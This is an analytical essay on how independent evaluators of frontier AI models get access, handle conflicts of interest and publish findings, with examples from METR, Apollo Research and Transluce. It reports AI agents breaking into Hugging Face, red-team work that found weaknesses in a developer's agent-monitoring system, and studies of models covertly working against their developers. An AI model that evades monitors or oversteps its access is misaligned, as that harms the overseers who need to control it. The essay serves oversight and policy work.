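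The formula for the value of a clean report shows roughly when removing people with conflicts is worth the lost expertise. Suppose that removing them lowers a team's chance of finding a problem from 80% to 70%, and lowers its chance of suppressing what it finds to zero. Readers then benefit if the original team would have suppressed more than 12.5% of its findings. The real figure may well be lower than that when the conflict is a shared office or an old friendship, in which case removing the expert would be a mistake, but it could easily be higher for an evaluator about to join the company.

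The scarcity of experts is a good reason to tolerate evaluators' past jobs, but not their shares or job talks, because people can sell shares or postpone a conversation about a job without losing any expertise. Recusal also usually applies to one company at a time, so a former OpenAI employee who has sold their OpenAI shares can still test models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. People with a conflict can also explain how a system works, or help build a test, while others write the conclusions.

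The supply of evaluators can also grow. METR mentioned strong interest from job candidates in its *June 2026 progress report*, and it advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies. But those companies also pay staff in shares, which a non-profit cannot match.

The scarcity of qualified people matters most for cooling-off periods after someone leaves an evaluator. Someone who has assessed all the leading developers might have to stay out of the best-paid part of the industry for a year or more, and might never take the evaluator's job on those terms. Paying people during the wait would help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests contractual cooling-off periods for evaluators who work on site, but to protect the developer's secrets. Such a contract would mainly stop evaluators from joining a rival. Unless it also barred them from joining the developer they assessed,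 that developer would be the easiest place for them to go next, which is the opposite of what independence requires.

### Which posts need strict rules

It is sensible to draw the line between people who can change or leave out a finding without a colleague noticing and people who can't. The periods below are judgements, and they could be longer if the profession were larger.

| Post | Past job at the developer | Job talks | Shares | Partner or close relative at the developer |
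|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the conclusions, and managers who can change them | Two-year wait | Recusal | Bar | Recusal |
| Testers who read raw results | Disclosure, and no work on systems they helped to build | Recusal | Bar | Recusal if the relative works on the system or runs the company |
| Board members | Disclosure | Recusal | Bar | Recusal from decisions about that developer |
| Outside specialists who write or check part of a test | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure |
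| Staff with no role in the assessment | Disclosure to the evaluator | Disclosure to the evaluator | Disclosure to the evaluator | Disclosure to the evaluator |

Managers should follow the same rules as authors because they control the authors' pay and promotion. A biologist who writes twenty questions about viruses need only disclose any ties to the developer, provided that someone else checks the questions and scores the answers. Anyone who writes the conclusions should also wait a year before joining the developer, as senior auditors do before joining a client. Disclosure should normally be enough for friendships, unless the evaluation assesses a close friend's own work.

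All these rules depend on people declaring their ties honestly, and at present evaluators mostly check their own declarations. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. This non-profit would set standards, subject to a government's approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An evaluator that made a false declaration could then lose the right to do the work, which is a much stronger reason for honesty than the risk of public criticism.

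## Who decides what the evaluator may see

An evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a developer still needs that developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The developer chooses the version, sets the time limit, and decides which records the evaluator may read, which staff may answer questions and whether to invite it back.

These choices matter even when the developer hands over a lot of material. Suppose one in a thousand records of an AI agent's work contains something alarming. An evaluator who reads 3,000 records drawn at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one alarming record. If the developer picks the 3,000, nobody outside can work out the chance. The developer may have held back the worst records, or just sent the ones that were easiest to export.

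### Levels of access

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, which they believe match three standards mentioned in the code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Standard in the code |
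|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation | "More innovative" |

The type of access affects what an evaluator can find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator with black-box access who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next word. The evaluator can use them to calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for the model to give it. With white-box access, the evaluator can train the model further, which may bring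 out abilities that ordinary prompts don't.

An evaluator who knows how the developer ran its own tests can look for problems those tests missed. Time matters too, and the access periods that Charnock and colleagues describe range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. A longer period reduces missed problems, and it also reduces false alarms because evaluators can rerun a surprising test before they report the result.

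Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can help a competitor work out a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks, for example with accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an evaluator opens. But these logs would also show the developer what the evaluator was interested in.

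### Testing without an invitation

Outsiders can test a public model without asking the company that runs it, but they usually have to accept terms of service that forbid some of the methods they need, such as trying to get past the model's safeguards. The company can close their accounts if it notices. It might also threaten to sue, and American laws on computer hacking and copy protection leave some doubt about what testers may do. In 2024 OpenAI told a court that The New York Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, because the newspaper had got ChatGPT to reproduce its articles. The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright, so this was not typical safety research, but the accusation might still worry a cautious university lawyer.

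In the same year, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue people or close their accounts if they test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Since a criminal could also claim to be a researcher, universities or other trusted bodies might approve the testers, or companies might offer a proper appeal against suspensions.

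A safe harbour would help evaluators no developer wants to invite, but it would not give them access to unreleased models, internal records or staff.

### The first evaluators inside the companies

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes this as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. In the same period, METR tested the most capable internal models of four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report* and could read the models' raw chains of thought. An evaluator could therefore test a company's unreleased models without being embedded there, but had to be embedded, or nearly so, to examine the systems around them.

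The next embedded assessment took place at OpenAI in July and August, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

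These investigators' access to the model would not have met even AL1, yet they learned things about the incident that an outsider with an API account could not have. The three levels suit tests of a model better than investigations of a company.

On 12 August METR also began to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. This was about nine times as much work as the March pilot. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

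In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at the company. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the six METR employees with equipment and workspace. According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*), they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information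 with them as they would with alignment colleagues. It kept a right to redact some kinds of information but gave up the right to block publication.

Readers still learn little from METR's name on a report about what its staff could see. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which three of its staff had written without any of this access. They explain that they had taken on the work before the announcement and relied solely on the company's internal risk report. Under those older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

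### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. In the table, checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

| Assessor | Subject | People and time | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers |
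| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Continuing collaboration | The internal workings of models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then OpenAI's monitoring | Two planned assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |

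Critics soon pointed out that this was far less access than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

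OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce also expects broader access in an early 2027 follow-up, but says its pilot is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. This seems right, although "employee-like" is a vague standard, since a salesperson and a researcher have different access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a more useful standard, under which evaluators would get the same access as senior alignment researchers or staff who do similar risk assessments. They would also get anything else they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing.

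Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Publishing refusals is a reasonable substitute for a right of access when the developer cares about its reputation. It works less well if the evaluator doesn't know a document exists and so never asks for it.

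OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible for people who will handle company secrets, but a developer could also use it to exclude a known critic. If Transluce disagrees with a decision, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the final say stays within OpenAI and its foundation.

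METR's planned assessment deals best with the problem of who picks the sample. OpenAI has limited the first phase to one training run, but that run is the company's largest, so OpenAI probably didn't choose it to hide anything. Within that run and the agreed access, METR would set its own priorities and choose what to search for. METR could learn a lot about that run but little about any other.

### What evaluators gain by working on site

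The best argument for embedded work is that some of the risk now comes from how developers use their own models. An evaluator with only API access can't tell whether anyone reads the alerts from a company's monitoring system, or whether an internal agent can get around the limits on its permissions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Jacob Charnock and seven others, September 2026) argues that evaluators on site can examine these systems directly and follow up unexpected findings with the people who run them. Embedded evaluators could also start work sooner after an incident, because they would already know the systems and have an agreement in place.

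The paper also argues that on-site work is more secure because the developer can keep sensitive material on its own premises and machines. Evaluators are plausible targets for theft. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident, but a developer might reasonably hesitate to send its most valuable secrets to a small non-profit.

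Most of these benefits come from access rather than physical presence. According to the paper, evaluators could in theory work remotely, with access similar to that of remote employees. Being on site adds informal conversations, a better sense of how the organisation works and tighter control over documents.

It also creates daily contact between evaluators and the people whose work they assess, much as METR's shared research centre does. Remote work on a company laptop, with occasional visits, might keep most of the benefits and produce fewer friendships. Some of the paper's suggestions for protecting secrets also have drawbacks. If the developer supervises the evaluators' activity, it can see where an investigation is going before they reach a conclusion.

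### Small teams without authority

Gyges complained in September that METR has too few staff. That complaint is somewhat weaker since the team of six arrived at Anthropic in October. But six people can follow only a small part of what a large AI company does, and they still can't compel Anthropic to produce a document or stop it from releasing a model.

Anthropic can also end the arrangement, as Gyges points out, but doing so would hurt its reputation, because it has promoted the arrangement publicly and METR could tell people that it had lost access. This gives some protection against a sudden break, but much less against a gradual one, in which requests take longer each month and Anthropic starts holding the most informative meetings without METR.

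An evaluator outside the building would have no more authority and would probably know less. The objections are therefore a good argument against treating embedded evaluators as a substitute for a regulator, but not against having them. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation.

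### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. The American nuclear industry has similar inspectors. Both work on site, as METR's team does, but the companies they inspect can't make them leave.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Under its rules (10 C.F.R. 50.70), a plant must give them free office space and the same immediate access as its regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. This makes "employee-like access" a legal requirement in the nuclear industry. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors normally stay at one site for no more than seven years, and the commission can order a plant to shut down.

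Federal law (12 U.S.C. 481) lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), reassigns the lead examiner of each large bank after about five years. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they have recently examined.

Both regulators get most of their money from the companies they inspect. This is less harmful than an AI developer paying its evaluator, because a bank that dislikes a report can't stop paying or choose another regulator. A legal right of access and a compulsory fee can apparently make up for some lack of financial separation.

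Neither system is reliable, however. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, more than ten times the size of METR's team at Anthropic, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. US Senate investigators found that the bank had left data about the trades out of its routine reports. They also found that the OCC had failed to notice missing reports and had tolerated the bank's resistance to its questions. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

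Evaluators therefore need to use whatever access they have, and to keep asking when a company is slow to answer. Rotation should help, because a newcomer has no earlier leniency to defend. There are too few AI evaluation organisations to switch to a new one every few years, but METR could rotate individuals, who might each spend a year or two at Anthropic and then move to other work. Moving directly to a rival developer would be harder, because Anthropic would worry about its secrets.

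### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from staff who tell them where to look. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Employees will do this only if it seems safe, and an episode at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about whether it is.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

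The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

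Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to pass information to evaluators can still pass on something the rules forbid. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong have a reason to tell evaluators less.

OpenAI's list of approved employees may reassure the people on it, who know they are allowed to talk. It does little for everyone else, and the person who has noticed a problem may not be on the list. Anthropic's encouragement to share information with METR is better, but encouragement alone doesn't protect employees, who might still wonder what would happen if they told METR something that embarrassed a manager.

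Nuclear plant workers have firmer protection, because a separate federal rule (10 C.F.R. 50.7) forbids plants to dismiss or otherwise punish employees for giving safety information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI developers could offer similar protection by promising, in their contracts with evaluators and staff, that nothing an employee tells an embedded evaluator in good faith will count as a breach of confidentiality. Developers would give up fairly little, because the evaluators have already agreed to keep secrets and the developer can still ask for redactions before anything becomes public.

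## Who decides what is published

Evaluators working inside a developer can read far more than they can publish, because developers usually keep some control over the report in return for access. The developer may be able to block the report, remove material from it, delay it, or choose which results to disclose.

Blocking a report and removing parts of it harm readers in different ways. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 flawed systems and finds the problem in 80. If developers block those 80 reports, readers lose 80 warnings, but a clean report is as reliable as before, because the only published reports on flawed systems are still the 20 honest but mistaken clean ones. Removal can be worse for someone relying on a clean report, because a bad report without its damaging parts may look clean. In practice, the power to block can also lead to removal, since an evaluator who fears a veto may soften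 the report to get it published.

Delaying publication is sensible while a weakness is unfixed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. Software security handles such cases with a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes. Without a deadline, a developer could hold back a warning until it had replaced the affected model.

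A developer can also prevent a result from existing by withholding the model from evaluators. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

The table shows which powers developers had under five arrangements from 2026, as far as the parties have disclosed them.

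| Arrangement | Stop | Remove | Delay | Choose what anyone hears of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, four companies | No known right over the whole report | Non-public facts | No known right | Yes, by leaving silently |
| METR's October review for Anthropic | Yes | Any part | Yes, by withholding consent | Yes, through the veto |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | No known right | Any non-public information | No known right | In part, by declining requests for data |
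| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | No | Some kinds of information | No known right | In part, through access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No known right | Confidential information, and staff conversations that nobody has confirmed | No known right, but OpenAI wants time for fixes | In part, through the agreed questions and access |

### What Anthropic removed, and what it had already left out

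The October review had the worst terms of the five, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments led only to minor changes, none of which affected a conclusion.

Even without redactions, the public could not see all the evidence, because Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its own risk report. METR's reviewers read these examples in the internal version and thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Readers therefore learned which conclusion the omitted examples supported, which is probably the most useful thing an evaluator can tell them about evidence it can't show.

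An earlier review had a similar gap. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but a count of redactions misses material that was never in the draft. METR noted that the report relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and said it had not reviewed whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

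METR's assessment of 5 November had better terms, but the outcome was worse because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could say which findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned, however, that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, separates the evidence readers can examine from the rest. Scores on a composite of many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most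 of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

METR's overall range is hardly narrower than the one from the benchmarks alone, so the redactions may matter less for judging the speed than for judging its cause. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If AI's true share were 30%, the finding would be much less alarming, because new employees don't speed up the hiring of more employees the way better AI may speed up the building of better AI. Readers cannot see some of the evidence METR used to choose between these explanations.

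METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic's redactions affected this conclusion too. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

The public did learn something from the same access that it could not have learned otherwise. According to Brinsa, Anthropic estimated in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published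 the same day as the assessment, agrees that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public sentence contained nothing false, but it left out the company's doubt where it mattered most. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the omission.

### Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI limits the reasons OpenAI can give for a redaction, according to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. It will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged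 models to work against their developers and the other on tests, internal use and whether anyone would notice such behaviour. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

The ban on removing a finding just because it is unfavourable is weaker than it sounds. Almost everything inside a developer is confidential, so OpenAI can nearly always cite confidentiality, and Apollo can't tell whether that is the real reason. The right to tell readers about redactions protects Apollo better. A neutral person who could read a disputed passage and rule on whether it was confidential would protect it better still.

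Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might say that nobody reads a monitoring system's alerts at weekends. Apollo could publish this if it found the alerts unopened in the system's records. If the records didn't show who had opened the alerts, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation.

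Such a rule is defensible because employees can be wrong or have a grudge, and journalists also look for a second source. But some of the most useful facts about an organisation are not written down, and the company may be the only other source for them. METR had more freedom in its November assessment. It reported what individual researchers at Anthropic had said about their work, and the results of informal polls in which staff judged that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and readers could do the same. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI would have had to confirm such remarks first, unless Apollo could establish them some other way.

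If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A refusal would also be evidence about the remark. If OpenAI refused to confirm 90% of damaging remarks and 30% of harmless ones, each refusal would triple the odds that the remark was damaging. A developer that understood this might refuse to confirm harmless remarks more often, so Apollo should publish the number of requests as well as the number of refusals.

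### Should the evidence be public?

Financial auditors can publish a short opinion because accounting has detailed standards and readers know roughly what the auditors checked. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI has nothing comparable for the risk of losing control of AI systems. Cotra worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She argues that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on such tests. She also argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove.

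Cotra concludes that evaluators should spend less effort on verifying claims and more on producing evidence, as scientists do, and should publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgment on every difficult question.

Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety practices, which they mostly learn about from public documents because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Outside scientists, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Other people could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

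Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time rule out full transparency. METR's Hugging Face report explained its methods in an appendix but omitted the prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as its investigators can.

Developers reply that some evidence is too dangerous or valuable to publish. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious actors and that other parts, such as information about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see this information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It said the November redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds.

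This reason is hard to assess because it fits safety and profit motives equally well. If faster AI research is dangerous, nobody should publish instructions for it, but a company that cared only about its lead over competitors would redact exactly the same passages. Cotra's first benefit is also harder to achieve here. Developers can copy a competitor's monitoring without becoming faster, but evidence of how much AI speeds up research may also show how to speed it up.

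How long a redaction should last probably depends on the kind of secret. Readers can understand that a model provided a recipe for a pathogen without seeing the recipe, so they lose little if it is removed permanently. A weakness in a monitoring system needs to stay secret only until the developer has fixed it. Training methods lose commercial value as the industry catches up, so those redactions could expire after, say, eighteen months. By then it would be too late to act on the evidence, but outsiders could check whether METR had interpreted it well and decide how far to trust its next report.

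A developer can also show the evidence to a few more people without publishing it. On 27 November, the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Pip White refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White accepted that withholding the material made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

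The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger, because Anthropic's stated worry is about other developers, not MPs. The material could still leak, and the committee may not have the expertise to judge METR's analysis. The committee could appoint a second evaluator with no ties to METR, which might be better able to judge it.

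### Companies that leave silently

METR disclosed that a company could withdraw from its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 without public notice. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company began the process, disliked what METR found and withdrew. METR also acknowledged in the report that its interest in good relations with the companies had affected some of its judgement calls.

METR deserves credit for admitting both problems, and the four competitors may have agreed to take part only because they could withdraw quietly. The two problems could also reinforce each other, because an evaluator who knows that a company can withdraw unnoticed has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

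Publishing a list of participants before the work began would remove most of the difficulty. Companies could still leave, but people would ask why. Some would refuse to join on these terms, and their absence from the list would also be visible.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Publishing only selected results can mislead readers even when every published number is accurate. A well-known example in AI is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers advertise their places in its ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the site let a few large developers privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete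 in the ranking.

The advantage comes partly from luck. Suppose Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, and chance moved each score up or down by a typical 10 points (one standard deviation). The best of the 27 would on average have scored about 20 points above its true level, while a competitor that entered a single model would have gained nothing. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of chance by entering two identical copies of one model, which ended up 17 points apart. The versions a company tests differ in quality, so some of the gain comes from picking a better model. New votes after the release gradually correct the part due to luck, but companies usually quote the early score in the launch announcement.

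The site had already tightened its rules three weeks before the paper appeared, after Meta advertised a high ranking for a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and was not the one it released to the public. The site's operators disputed several of the paper's figures. They declined to publish scores for unreleased models, saying the public could not try them, but said they were open to changing how they choose models for comparison. Private testing continued. In August 2025, for instance, an image model called "nano-banana" attracted attention on the site before Google announced that the model was its own.

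Developers can also publish safety evaluations selectively, and the stakes are higher. A developer could commission five outside tests of a model and mention only three in its release documents. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, measured the effect of selective publication in medicine by comparing 74 trials registered with the American drug regulator with what appeared in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, only three were published as not positive, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and 22 were not published. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the regulator considered only 51% positive.

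Leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials in advance since 2005. AI evaluators could do the same by recording the model, the question and the date before they start, then later adding the report or explaining why there isn't one. Developers who don't want an entry to reveal an unreleased model could use a code name, as long as the register gave the real name at launch, or by a set date if the model never launched.

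### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Publication is also supposed to put pressure on companies to fix problems. The broadest evidence on whether it does comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), which collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated between March 2023 and August 2026. It classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks, and 179 of these met its criteria for significant risk.

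For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to credit the finding publicly. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

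The 86% includes any faults that companies fixed quietly or without mentioning who had found them, so it is not the share of problems they ignored. Brundage and colleagues describe such fixes before release, and confidential contracts may prevent the evaluator from mentioning them. The figure does show that the public usually can't tell whether a finding led to anything. This also matters for independence, because an evaluator whose findings get no public response has no public record of having made a difference.

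METR's work with Anthropic includes at least one visible response. METR reviewed a report on sabotage risk that Anthropic issued on 11 February 2026, and received a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, expected the public version to be updated to match, and promised a further review if new changes affected its opinion. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey, among other things, and expected Anthropic to revise that report too. A better argument that a model is safe is useful, but revising a report leaves the model and its safeguards unchanged, so it would probably not meet the Belfer Center's definition of a response.

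The Belfer Center paper recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, like those in other industries. US transport law has a simple version of this. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any part of it (49 U.S.C. 1135). An evaluator could ask for the same commitment in its contract, with the reply published beside the finding, so that the developer could still decline to act but would have to say so publicly.

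## Whose machines run the test

An evaluator that can publish whatever it likes may still be wrong about a model. Tests of unreleased models usually run on machines that the developer owns or rents, so the evaluator can't see which model wrote an answer or who else read the questions.

### What the owner of the hardware can do

Whoever controls the machines can give evaluators a different model from the one customers will get. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that developers may be tempted to do this because the most commercially useful version of a model may not do best in an evaluation. The paper compares this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls the rest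 of the time. An AI developer would not need software to detect tests, since it usually knows about every test and runs the system itself.

A model can also respond differently to some users without anyone swapping it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes Anthropic's June 2026 system card for its Claude Fable model. The card warned that Fable's answers would silently get worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier AI. An outsider testing how well Fable does AI research might have set off that classifier.

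The owner of the machines can also read the test questions. Many providers promise "zero data retention", which means keeping nothing from a request after answering it, but customers cannot check this. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) lists several failures that came to light in November 2026. The software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract not to. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, admitted that its security system had saved links from users' prompts and later opened them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, removed 125 services from its zero-retention list. To avoid this risk, some evaluators keep their best questions away from company servers. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on "semi-private" puzzles and held back the fully private ones.

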